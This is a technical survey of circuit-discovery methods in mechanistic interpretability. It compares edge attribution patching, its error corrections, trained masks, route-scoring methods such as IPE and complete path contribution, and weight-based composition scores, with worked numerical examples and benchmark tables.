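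Gradients at the clean point give every connection a score of zero if the metric is KL divergence. The divergence between the patched and ordinary outputs is zero when nothing is patched, and it can't go below zero, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. This limitation matters because KL divergence works for any task, while a logit difference requires someone to specify the right and wrong answers. Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using task-specific metrics. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because most of its gradients come from mixtures, where the divergence is no longer at its minimum.

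### Training a mask

Another way to choose connections is to optimize the whole selection at once. Conmy and colleagues adapted one such method, Subnetwork Probing, which gives each component a mask value. A component with a value of 1 keeps its own output, a component with a value of 0 gets the counterfactual output, and values in between blend the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the values together to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the values towards 0. The method then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

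Edge Pruning, which dates from 2024, puts the mask on connections. The receiver's input becomes

x(r) = Σₛ [m(s, r) · s + (1 − m(s, r)) · s(counterfactual)]

where s is the sender's output in the current run and m(s, r) the mask value of its connection to r. Because the values train together, the fate of one connection depends on which others remain, something that separate scores can't take into account. The price is a training run for every task and a choice of penalty strength. Each receiver also needs its own blend of the earlier outputs in place of the shared residual stream, which takes more memory.

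A trained mask might also fit a circuit that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues ran their methods on control networks with reset weights. Subnetwork Probing could still lower the divergence on these networks, especially with zeros as replacement values, and they take this as evidence that the method is somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. The same control would be worth running on Edge Pruning, which has far more values to adjust than a mask over components.

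### How large the errors are

Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact patching for the connections of a small model that completes Python documentation. The two agreed poorly, with an R² of 0.27. They interpreted the fitted line's slope of 0.53 as EAP overestimating by about a factor of two, although this much scatter can flatten a fitted line by itself. The worst outliers they examined were all connections from the embedding.

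For larger models, the most detailed figures are for single components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested attribution patching, the version of the method that scores components, on models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The median error for attention heads was 4 to 7% in four models. The estimates were much worse for the inputs to MLP neurons (33 to 35%) and for whole MLP outputs (46%, tested in only one model).

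The heads that matter most had larger errors than the typical head. Zhang and Wang took the five heads with the largest exact effects and divided these heads' mean error by the range of exact effects across heads. The table shows the result as a percentage for some of their fourteen model-task combinations, before and after three corrections.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
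|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

The second-order correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for the way the slope itself changes:

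estimate = δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

Here a is the component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to a. H would be far too large to write out, but the formula uses only the product Hδ, which can be computed by backpropagating through the first backward pass. The multi-step version divides the shift into equal parts and recomputes the formula at the start of each part.

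In Pythia 410M on IOI, the shifts were so large that the single-step correction overshot and doubled the error. The correction would also leave the estimate in the ReLU example at −3, because the function is a straight line around x = 1 and its second derivative there is 0. Five steps would bring the estimate to −1.2. Zhang and Wang's derivation assumes a smooth network, which holds for models that use GeLU or SiLU, smooth alternatives to the ReLU. They also tried correcting with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, but this produced errors above 750% because most of the curvature came from the response of the rest of the network.

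The results on factual recall are harder to interpret. The integrated gradients in the table move one head at a time, so with enough steps they should converge on that head's exact effect. Yet the error on Gemma is still 41% after ten steps, and the error on Pythia IOI was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with thirty-five. If more steps don't help, something other than curvature probably causes part of the error, but Zhang and Wang don't say what.

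One head in GPT-2 small illustrates what an error of this kind does to a circuit. Head 4.11 ranks seventh by exact effect on IOI. Attribution patching gave it less than a quarter of its true effect and put it in 27th place, outside any small selection. The second-order correction moved it up to twelfth. (Zhang and Wang call it a Duplicate Token head, but Wang and colleagues' circuit lists it as a Previous Token head.)

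To save computation, a researcher can correct only the doubtful estimates. Zhang and Wang flag components where the ratio of the second-order term's size to the first-order estimate's size is high. In Pythia 410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had an error that large. This check would miss a kink like the ReLU's, because the second-order term there is 0.

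The added computing time is small when the program handles the whole graph together. On 100 examples, scoring all of GPT-2 small's connections on one GPU took 1.6 seconds with EAP, 4.9 with EAP-IG and 5.8 with the single-step correction. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 179,749 connections, EAP took 5.9 seconds and the correction 6.1. However, correcting everything at once makes each component's second-order term include its joint effects with all the others. These effects are absent when an experimenter patches that component alone.

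### A few exact measurements

Exactly patching one component also reveals the error in its estimate, and other components may share that error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses this in a method called GUIDED-AP. On a single prompt, the method patches a small pilot sample of neurons, spread evenly over the ranking from small estimates to large ones. It then adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate, and uses its remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

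Suppose the errors in a pilot of five neurons are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90. The median, 0.03, is close to most of these errors, while the mean, 0.20, is not close to any of them. In the experiments, the median beat the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

The models were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B, and the budget was 256 exact measurements per layer, about 1% of the neurons in the largest model. The comparison method used the same running time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates and left the other estimates unchanged. GUIDED-AP reduced the mean error by 17 to 26% on Gemma, 11 to 24% on the 14B model and 14 to 18% on the 32B model, and took 1.3 to 6.5 seconds per layer. The correction needed a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse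 in eight of nine cases.

The errors were already small, around 1% of the total effect, so how much these reductions matter depends on the accuracy a study needs. On IOI with Gemma, GUIDED-AP was 7.9 times as fast as patching the largest estimates at getting the error below 1%. On subject–verb agreement, plain patching reached that target sooner, and on factual recall GUIDED-AP's error fell only to 1.2%.

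Errors can also repeat from one prompt to the next. For the attention heads of Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers learned each head's usual error (exact effect minus estimate) from a set of calibration prompts, then added it to the head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual recall, this removed 75 to 79% of the error in the averages without exact measurements on the new prompts. On IOI, it increased the error for Qwen2.5 by 52%. Where the correction helped, they project that it would save as much computation as the calibration used after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

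GUIDED-AP corrects component scores and has not been tried on connections, where it would leave many more estimates unchecked. Other methods change the values computed in the backward pass. Relevance patching, introduced in 2025, replaces the gradients with propagation coefficients. Zhang and Wang cite it as improving circuit faithfulness but left it out of their own comparison because it works on different units.

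*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores components without a counterfactual prompt. The method collects the gradients of the task loss with respect to the model's weights over many paraphrases. A singular value decomposition then finds the few directions these gradients share, treating each layer's attention heads as one group and its MLP as another. A head or MLP matrix ranks high if it accounts for much of those directions and if the gradients in its group point the same way from one example to the next. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, the rankings matched or beat those of the EAP methods, and all of the top ten heads for IOI in GPT-2 small belonged to the known circuit. The method does not show which component feeds which, and it scores a head by its value and output matrices only, leaving out the queries and keys.

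### Accurate scores and working circuits

All these corrections are meant to approximate the result of exact patching, one component or connection at a time. Matching that result doesn't guarantee a good circuit. Suppose two connections carry a and b, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and the output is a + b, capped at 1. Patching either one alone leaves the output at 1.

| Method | Connection a | Connection b | Circuit's output |
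|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one at a time | 0 | 0 | 0, since it keeps neither |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | 0, since it keeps neither |
| EAP-IG | −½ | −½ | 1, since it keeps both |
| ACDC, testing a first | cut | kept | 1 |

The exact scores have no error, but the circuit built from them fails. EAP-IG's estimates of both effects are off by ½, yet it selects a working circuit because it moves a and b together and so detects the slope below the ceiling. ACDC also finds a working circuit, but it omits half of the mechanism.

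Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from all three kinds of score on six tasks in GPT-2 small. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they used counterfactual activations on all connections outside it and scored the result on a scale from 0 for the counterfactual run to 1 for the full model. They sought circuits with 1 to 2% of the connections that recover at least 85% of performance. The circuits from EAP-IG were as faithful as those from EAP or more so. Exact patching has no approximation error in its scores, but its circuits were better than both on only some tasks. A greedy search over the scored connections also gave more faithful circuits than keeping the top n.

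The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, provides common tasks and measures for such comparisons, and the BlackboxNLP workshop that year ran a shared task on the same problem. MIB tests circuits of several sizes and summarises the results in two numbers, CPR and CMD. CPR is the area under the curve of recovered performance when connections are added in order of their signed scores, so higher is better. It can exceed 1 because this order leaves out the connections that work against the answer. CMD measures how far the curve is from the full model's performance when connections are added in order of absolute score, so lower is better. Zhang and Wang report both numbers for six combinations of model and task, using second-order scores computed for each connection in isolation.

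| Model and task | EAP (CPR / CMD) | EAP-IG (CPR / CMD) | Second-order, five steps (CPR / CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
| Gemma 2 2B, IOI | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
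| Gemma 2 2B, science questions | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

Of the three methods, the second-order scores give the best circuits on both measures in five of the six rows. These are the developers' own tests, and they don't cover the benchmark's Llama model. EAP-IG is better than EAP by CPR in every row but worse by CMD in all three Gemma rows, so the choice between them depends on whether a researcher wants a circuit that performs the task well or one that behaves like the full model.

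On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, the five-step correction reduced the estimation error for the most important heads from 16.5% to 6.6%. But the circuit built from the corrected connection scores matched the full model's behaviour less closely than the one built from plain EAP scores, with a CMD of 0.054 against 0.045.

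## How can whole routes from input to output be measured?

A circuit made of high-scoring connections contains many chains that run from the input to the output. The scores don't show which of these chains carry a signal all the way, because each score covers everything that reaches the connection and everything that leaves it.

### Strong connections without a strong route

Suppose components p and q both feed a component m, which copies p's signal into one direction of the residual stream and q's signal into another. Component u reads only the first direction, v reads only the second, and each adds what it reads to the logit. All signals are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching any one of the connections p→m, q→m, m→u and m→v lowers the logit by 1, so all four get the same score. These connections form four chains, but only p→m→u and q→m→v carry a signal, because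 changing p doesn't affect v and changing q doesn't affect u. If u read q's signal and v read p's, the other two chains would carry the signals instead, but the connection scores would be the same.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this problem non-transitivity. B can depend on A, and C on B, without C depending on A. In a common example, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking keeps her alive, but her survival does not depend on the boulder.

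Testing every route separately would avoid the problem, but there are far too many. In the graph that ACDC uses, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes as the standard for circuit discovery, a route through GPT-2 small has 13 ways past each attention layer (through one of the heads, or straight on in the residual stream) and 2 ways past each MLP layer:

(13 × 2)¹² = 26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶

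The 11,611 connections of GPT-2 small combine into almost 10¹⁷ routes. Counting the query, key and value branches separately gives 37 ways past each attention layer and about 2.7 × 10²² routes. Token positions multiply the number again, because a head can draw on any earlier position. The count also depends on which units make up a route. UNPACK recovers routes between attention and MLP layers, while other methods trace routes through learned features inside the layers.

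### Following the largest parts backwards

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, look for the important part of the graph without patching. Their nodes are the states of the residual stream at each token position, after each attention layer and each MLP layer. Each state is the sum of the previous state and the vectors that the components added. They split each attention head's output by source position, so that each vector represents what one head copied from one token.

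If y is the sum and z one of its parts, the weight of z depends on how close it lies to y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing a part's proximity by the total proximity of all parts gives its share. For example, using numbers instead of vectors, if y = 4 is the sum of 3, 2 and −1, the proximities are 3, 2 and 0, so the shares are 60%, 40% and 0%.

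The search starts at the final state of the last token. It keeps each incoming vector whose share exceeds a threshold, moves to the states those vectors came from, and repeats the procedure down to the embeddings. This requires only one forward pass. Ferrando and Voita report that the method takes 5 seconds for 50 IOI examples, and compare this with the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC.

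For IOI on GPT-2 small, this search selected mostly heads from the known circuit, plus several heads that were active on nearly every prompt. These generic heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head was active on prompts with three different names. The Previous Token heads were important on both the IOI prompts and the three-name prompts, which patching between the two cannot reveal.

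A comparison on the greater-than task supports a similar point. Replacing the starting year with one ending in 01, as in the original patching study, hardly changed which heads were important, but using a year ending in 00 reduced the importance of the greater-than heads. Ferrando and Voita argue that the original counterfactual hides some of the mechanism because a model still has to compare numbers to continue correctly after 01.

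The method needs no counterfactual, so it could also be run on ordinary web text with Llama 2 7B. The most important heads within their layers included those that attend to the previous token and, in the lower layers, those that join the pieces of a split word.

The shares describe the make-up of the stream and don't measure its effect on the model's answer. In the example with 3, 2 and −1, the shares would be the same if raising y made the right answer less likely. The part that opposes the sum gets a share of zero, even if it determines which token the model predicts. Ferrando and Voita also treat the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor as constants, so the method cannot measure a component's influence on a later head's attention.

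The weights also don't account for what each component reads. When the search reaches an MLP layer, it moves to the stream below and keeps the largest parts, including any that the MLP's input weights would filter out. In the example with p and q, it could follow v back to m and then to p, although v never uses p's signal. The search therefore outputs a pruned graph in which each step is locally large, but it doesn't score whole chains.

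### Removing one route at a time

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, do score individual routes. IPE stands for Isolating Path Effects. For a route through components 1, 2 and 3, with clean inputs x and component functions f, the method computes the change that each component passes to the next:

Δ₁ = f₁(counterfactual input) − f₁(x₁)
Δ₂ = f₂(x₂ + Δ₁) − f₂(x₂)
Δ₃ = f₃(x₃ + Δ₂) − f₃(x₃)

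It then adds Δ₃ to the final residual stream and measures the change in the output. Changing the first line to Δ₁ = −f₁(x₁) removes the route instead of giving it counterfactual content. Only the components on the route have to run again.

An edge score differs from an IPE score because everything after the patched connection is recomputed. Patching p→m changes m's output, and this change can reach u, v and any other reader of m. IPE sends the change to only one reader. The result is −1 for p→m→u and 0 for p→m→v, because the change lies in a direction that v does not read. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path patching gives the same effect when one route carries the counterfactual and all others stay clean. IPE adds a way to search for such routes.

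The search runs backwards from the logits. It scores the partial route from a component to the output, extends it by one earlier component if the score passes a threshold, and stops otherwise. This assumes that no complete route is stronger than the partial route it extends, which is false when contributions cancel. If a component m receives +5 along one connection and −5 along another, its output may be 0, and the search will drop m and both strong routes through it. Brunello and colleagues also considered searching forwards from the embeddings, but scoring an unfinished route exactly would then require a full forward pass, and gradient estimates were poor in the lower layers.

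On IOI in GPT-2 small, IPE recovered 97.5% of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6% of the connections. Lowering the threshold recovers more, but the computation required grows exponentially. The next table gives results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as CPR / CMD, where higher CPR and lower CMD are better.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5, IOI | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
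|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Exact patching of single connections | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| IPE, removing routes | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| IPE, counterfactual routes | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

With counterfactuals, IPE matches exact patching of single connections on GPT-2 small. It does much worse on Qwen2.5, which has more layers, and Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few connections there. Information Flow Routes scores close to random on IOI in Qwen2.5, but the benchmark tests circuits against counterfactual activations, which the method doesn't use. The two IPE rows for GPT-2 show how much using counterfactuals can affect the score.

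The benchmark also can't test the distinctive feature of a route score, which is that it records which connections belong together. The benchmark ranks connections, so Brunello and colleagues gave each connection the sum of the scores of all routes through it, which discards this information.

### Splitting an MLP layer into separate inputs

Routes are hard to separate because they meet in nonlinear components. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, try to make the whole graph of GPT-2 small linear. An MLP layer reads the stream X plus the output of attention, and they write its response as

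mlp(attn(X) + X) = mlp(attn(X)) + mlp(X) + compensation

The equation holds exactly because the compensation term is defined as the joint response minus the two separate responses, which is the interaction effect of the two inputs. For a single ReLU with inputs 3 and −1, the joint response is ReLU(2) = 2, the separate responses are 3 and 0, and the compensation is −1. Splitting attention into heads gives 29 terms per layer: the stream itself, twelve heads, the MLP's response to the stream, its responses to each of the twelve heads, two compensation terms and a bias.

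Only the first 26 of these can be part of a route. The decomposition reproduces the model's output without loss, but the routes built from it leave out everything that an MLP layer computes from a combination of inputs. They also depend on the layer's response to one head's output alone, an input the layer never receives in an ordinary run. The formula normalises this output separately, which scales a weak signal up to the size of a strong one.

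The rest of the method finds routes associated with a skill, such as repeating a sequence from earlier in the text. Chen and colleagues use ACDC to prune the graph for many samples of text and for two altered versions of each. One version is designed to keep the text's background but not the skill, and the other to show what the last token predicts by itself. A route counts towards the skill when it appears in the circuit for the original text but in neither of the circuits for the altered versions. They keep the routes that meet this test in a large enough share of samples.

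This share measures how often a route appears, not how much it carries. A route appears whenever all its connections survive pruning, so p→m→v would count even though it carries nothing.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the selected routes matter by removing them and checking whether the model still gave its original answer. It did so in at most 8% of cases after they removed a skill's routes, which numbered between 325 and 622, compared with 18 to 30% after they removed 500 random routes. But the damage was hardly specific to the skill. Removing the routes for in-context learning, the ability to continue a pattern set by examples in the prompt, left at most 1% of answers intact on samples that required only information about the previous token. Chen and colleagues believe that complex skills are built on simpler ones. Shared routes would explain part of this result, but if skills share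 routes, the test cannot show which skill a route serves.

They support that belief by measuring overlap. Of the connections on induction routes, 74% also lay on previous-token routes, compared with 19% for the plain ACDC circuits. However, the reverse figure, the share of previous-token connections that induction also uses, would better test whether induction contains the simpler skill. All of these results come from GPT-2 small.

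### Multiplying derivatives along a route

Another way to handle nonlinear components is to move the input in very small steps. Within a tiny step the network behaves almost linearly, so the effect of each route is well defined, and the effects of all steps can be added up. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, turn this idea into a score. Let x be the input under study, x′ a baseline input such as a black image, and y the output. For a route from input entry x₀ through units h₁, h₂, …, hₙ,

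C(route) = (x₀ − x₀′) ∫₀¹ (∂h₁/∂x₀) · (∂h₂/∂h₁) · … · (∂y/∂hₙ) dα

The derivatives are evaluated at the mixed input x′ + α(x − x′), where α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Each derivative measures how strongly one unit on the route responds to the unit before it, and their product is the effect of a small change that travels only along this route. EAP-IG also averages derivatives between two inputs, but it gives each connection a single score for all the routes that continue from it.

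These contributions always sum to the difference between the output on x and the output on x′, a property called completeness. The proof takes three steps:

1. The output difference is the integral of the slope dy/dα from 0 to 1.
2. By the chain rule, the slope at each α is a sum with one product of derivatives for every route.
3. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so integrating each product separately divides the whole difference among the routes.

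Adding up the contributions of all routes through a neuron gives that neuron's contribution, and the same holds for a connection. The totals agree at every level, so it makes sense to compare cancellation between neurons with cancellation between routes.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, had already applied chained derivatives of this kind to a language model. BERT fills in masked words, and their baseline was the embedding of the mask token. They began with all the routes from one word to the output, then went layer by layer, choosing the node that kept the most influence. On the resulting routes, 75.4% of the steps bypassed the attention heads through the residual stream. In one sentence about farmers, the information that the subject was plural stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where a single head moved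 it to the masked verb. The search is greedy, so it may have missed stronger routes that started with a weaker step.

### Finding the strongest routes

Liu and colleagues replace the greedy choice with a search that is guaranteed to find the strongest routes. The search first works backwards from the output and records, for every neuron and every value of α, the largest absolute product of derivatives along any route from that neuron to the output. For each partial route, it then multiplies this value by the product so far and sums over the values of α, which gives an upper limit on the strength of every route that begins that way.

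The algorithm keeps a list of unfinished routes ordered by this limit and always extends the one at the top. Finished routes enter the same list with their exact size. A finished route that reaches the top is at least as strong as every route not yet found, because its size is no smaller than any remaining limit. The limits use absolute values, so cancellation cannot misdirect this search as it can IPE's.

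In a twelve-layer network with 128 neurons per layer, finding the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ routes took 11 minutes on a laptop. The search is not guaranteed to be this fast in general. Liu and colleagues calculate that the neuron-level derivatives between one pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes to store. Grouping neurons into heads reduces the number of units but makes the limits harder to compute.

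The exact search also shows that the strength of individual connections is a poor guide to the strongest routes. In a network with three hidden layers trained to recognise handwritten digits, a search that kept the strongest connections at each layer had to list about 100 times as many routes as requested to include all the true strongest ones. A search over the strongest neurons had to list about 100 times as many as that.

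In the same network, roughly 0.1% of the routes accounted for half of the output, compared with 1% of the connections and nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the computation is sparser at the level of routes. But the network has 1.6 billion routes, so an explanation using 0.1% of them would still include more than a million routes, while 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons.

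### Cancellation in image networks and a retina model

One neuron in the first layer of the digit network was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3", because its 16,384 routes to that score carried large positive and negative amounts that nearly cancelled. Across all the neurons in the layer, cancellation was about three times as large between routes as between connections. Two other networks with different random starting weights gave almost the same result.

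Liu and colleagues found similar cancellation in a model of the mouse retina. The model has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, so it has 256 routes through pairs of channels. For the 36 recorded cells, the positive and negative contributions together had a median size 6.2 times that of the net output.

The only transformer they studied is ViT-B/16, an image classifier with twelve layers of twelve heads each. They chose two layers at a time and sorted the routes by whether each one went through a head or stayed in the residual stream at each layer. The score for a pair of heads adds up all the routes through both, including those that pass through other components in between, so it does not measure the direct connection alone.

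At layers 3 and 9, on 50 images of pill bottles, routes through a head in one layer and the stream in the other contributed most. Pairs of heads contributed little in total, but their contributions were both positive and negative, varied from image to image, and sometimes switched sign. The choice of layers made a large difference. At layers 1 and 10, nearly the whole output came from routes that bypassed the heads of both layers, while at layers 5 and 10 the largest share passed through a head in layer 5. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know what the head pairs compute. They ran no experiments on language models, so we don't know whether their search and cancellation measures are useful there.

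### Scores that add up

A small network from the same study shows what completeness does with a nonlinear step. It has inputs a and b, a unit c = ab and an output

d = a + b − ab

Each input has a direct route to d and another through c. Let a = 1 and b = 2, so that d = 1, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs. As α goes from 0 to 1, the inputs move from the baseline to these values, with a = α and b = 2α. The derivative of −ab with respect to a is −b = −2α, and its integral over α is −1. The table compares the contributions with two effects of patching.

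| Route | Contribution | Effect with all other routes intact | Effect with all other routes at the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Only the contributions add up to the actual output. They divide the product ab equally between the two routes it needs. Removing either route with everything else intact eliminates the product, so the second column counts it twice. IPE scores double-count joint effects in the same way. The last column never counts the product, just as the skill-path decomposition misses joint effects when it omits the compensation terms.

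Under this division, the contributions of a are +1 and −1, which total 0. Yet setting a to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2. Likewise, the route a→c→d contributes −1, but removing it raises the output by 2. The contributions account for the output's change from the baseline as both inputs grew together, which can differ from the effect of removing one route from the finished computation.

Route contributions also change with the baseline. If the baseline is a = 0 and b = 2, only a differs from the input. The route a→c→d then contributes −2, and both routes from b contribute 0. The sum over all routes is −1, the difference between d = 1 and the new baseline output of 2. On the digit network, Liu and colleagues compared black, grey, white and average images as baselines. The lists of strongest routes generally overlapped by more than 80%. But on a few images, almost every route's contribution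 changed sign, because the neuron under study was more active on the image than on one baseline and less active than on the other. Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image, and using a counterfactual prompt as the baseline would explain only the difference between two particular prompts.

Completeness also doesn't determine a unique set of scores. Removing the routes one after another, without restoring them, gives effects that also add up to the total. In the example, whichever of the two routes through c is removed first gets −2 and the other gets 0. Averaging a route's effect over all removal orders gives its Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result. Here the Shapley value equals the route's contribution, but in general the two can differ. With k routes, computing a route's exact Shapley value requires measuring its effect under all 2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations of the other routes,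 while contributions require only derivatives.

In practice, the contributions can still be close to the effects of patching. Liu and colleagues patched the 100 strongest routes of the neuron that was active on images of a 3, while holding many sets of other neurons at their baseline values. Each route's contribution closely followed its patching effect. Patching all the positive or all the negative routes together also changed the output by about the sum of their contributions. But this was a ReLU network without attention. In an attention head, the attention weights multiply the values, so signals from different routes form a product, like ab in the example. Removing either signal can remove the whole product, while the contributions split it between them.

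## Can connections be read from the weights alone?

Every measurement described so far needs at least one prompt, and most need two. A trained model's weights are the same on every prompt, so if they showed which components read from which, a researcher could map the connections once, without choosing prompts or replacement values.

### Products of weight matrices

The residual stream only adds up what components write to it. Normalisation aside, a vector z that head s has collected through its value branch therefore enters the query of a later head r as

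z · O(s) · Q(r)

where O(s) is the output matrix of s and Q(r) the query matrix of r. Elhage and colleagues call the product O(s)Q(r) virtual weights, because it acts like a weight matrix running directly from one head to the other, even with many layers in between. In GPT-2 small, O(s) has 64 rows and 768 columns, Q(r) has 768 rows and 64 columns, and the product is a 64 × 64 matrix.

The entries of O(s) mean little on their own, because rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change them all without changing the model's behaviour. The rotations cancel in the product of O(s) and a matrix that reads from the stream.

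### One number per connection

To compare pairs of heads, Elhage and colleagues reduce each product to a composition score. For the sender it uses W = V(s)O(s), the map from what s attends to onto what it writes. For the receiver it uses a matrix R that depends on the branch:

| Branch of the receiver | R |
|---|---|
| Query | Q(r) K(r)ᵀ |
| Key | K(r) Q(r)ᵀ |
| Value | V(r) O(r) |

score = ‖W R‖ / (‖W‖ · ‖R‖)

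Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The query row includes the key matrix because a query has an effect only through its match with keys. The score is 0 if the branch reads none of the directions that s writes, and it can't exceed 1.

Elhage and colleagues computed the composition score for a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers. One first-layer head, which attends mostly to the previous token, stood out for its connections to the keys of second-layer heads. The second-layer heads that read from it are induction heads. To see what the connection carries, they multiplied its matrices through to the token vocabulary, which gives a score for every pair of a query token and a token just before the attended position. The eigenvalues of this matrix were overwhelmingly positive, which roughly means that tokens match themselves,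 as induction requires. This was a separate check on the mechanism, because a high composition score does not imply positive eigenvalues.

The published diagram of these scores contained an error because a software shortcut reordered the matrices in a way that preserves eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. The result responded strongly to the induction mechanism and filtered out other connections, so the diagram looked cleaner than it should have. The corrected diagram still shows the connection from the Previous Token head, but it also shows two of the Induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

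### How high a score has to be

Two heads with nothing to do with each other still overlap. In GPT-2 small, each head writes to 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and each branch of a later head reads 64. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions averages 1/768. Adding this up over all pairs of a written and a read direction gives the overlap to expect by chance:

64 × 64 / 768 ≈ 5.3 dimensions

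If each head amplifies all its directions equally, the composition score is √overlap / 64. The chance score is then √5.3 / 64 ≈ 0.036, and two heads that share all 64 dimensions score only √64 / 64 = 0.125. A score of 0.05 would therefore be well above chance, even though it is small on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores near 1 require both heads to put almost all their weight on a single shared direction.

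For this reason, Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape. Most heads in their model scored well below that average, which suggests that training moved their directions apart.

Subtracting the baseline isn't enough in a larger model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, computed composition scores in GPT-2 small for connections that earlier patching had established in the IOI circuit. The connected heads did not reliably score higher than random ones.

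Part of the explanation is that heads amplify some directions far more than others. Let s write unit directions wᵢ with gains σᵢ, and let r read unit directions rⱼ with gains τⱼ. Then

score² = Σᵢⱼ σᵢ² τⱼ² (wᵢ · rⱼ)² / (Σᵢ σᵢ² · Σⱼ τⱼ²)

Suppose each head has two directions, with gains of 10 and 1. One written direction coincides with one read direction, and all the others are orthogonal.

| Directions that coincide | Composition score | Shared dimensions |
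|---|---|---|
| the two with gain 10 | 100/101 ≈ 0.99 | 1 |
| the two with gain 1 | 1/101 ≈ 0.01 | 1 |

In a 768-dimensional stream, the second score is below the chance level of 0.036, even though r reads one of the two directions perfectly. Unequal gains also make chance scores more variable, because a few accidental alignments between strong directions can dominate the sum.

### Splitting a head into single directions

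Merullo and colleagues deal with this by splitting the sender. A singular value decomposition writes its matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Part k reads the input's component along uₖ, multiplies it by σₖ, and writes the result along vₖ. A GPT-2 head has 64 such parts, ordered from the largest σₖ to the smallest. When a single part replaces W in the composition score, σₖ cancels, so strong signals no longer mask weak ones.

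With this change, the four S-Inhibition heads each had a part that scored far above the others for the query branch of Name Mover 9.9. In head 8.6, this was part 2 (counting from zero), which scored five standard deviations above the head's average. Duplicate Token head 3.0 had two such parts for the value branch of an S-Inhibition head. Starting from one part of S-Inhibition head 7.9, Merullo and colleagues could pick out much of the IOI circuit among the highest scores. They identified it by eye and needed the earlier patching study to know where to start.

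Splitting does not help everywhere. The composition score first proved useful for key connections from Previous Token heads to Induction heads, but the one from head 4.11 to head 5.5 showed no outlier, possibly because the signal is spread over many directions.

These scores show that one head could read what another writes. To test whether the model uses the directions, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the right name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Setting the gain of an S-Inhibition head's highest-scoring part to zero generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, but had little effect for head 7.3.

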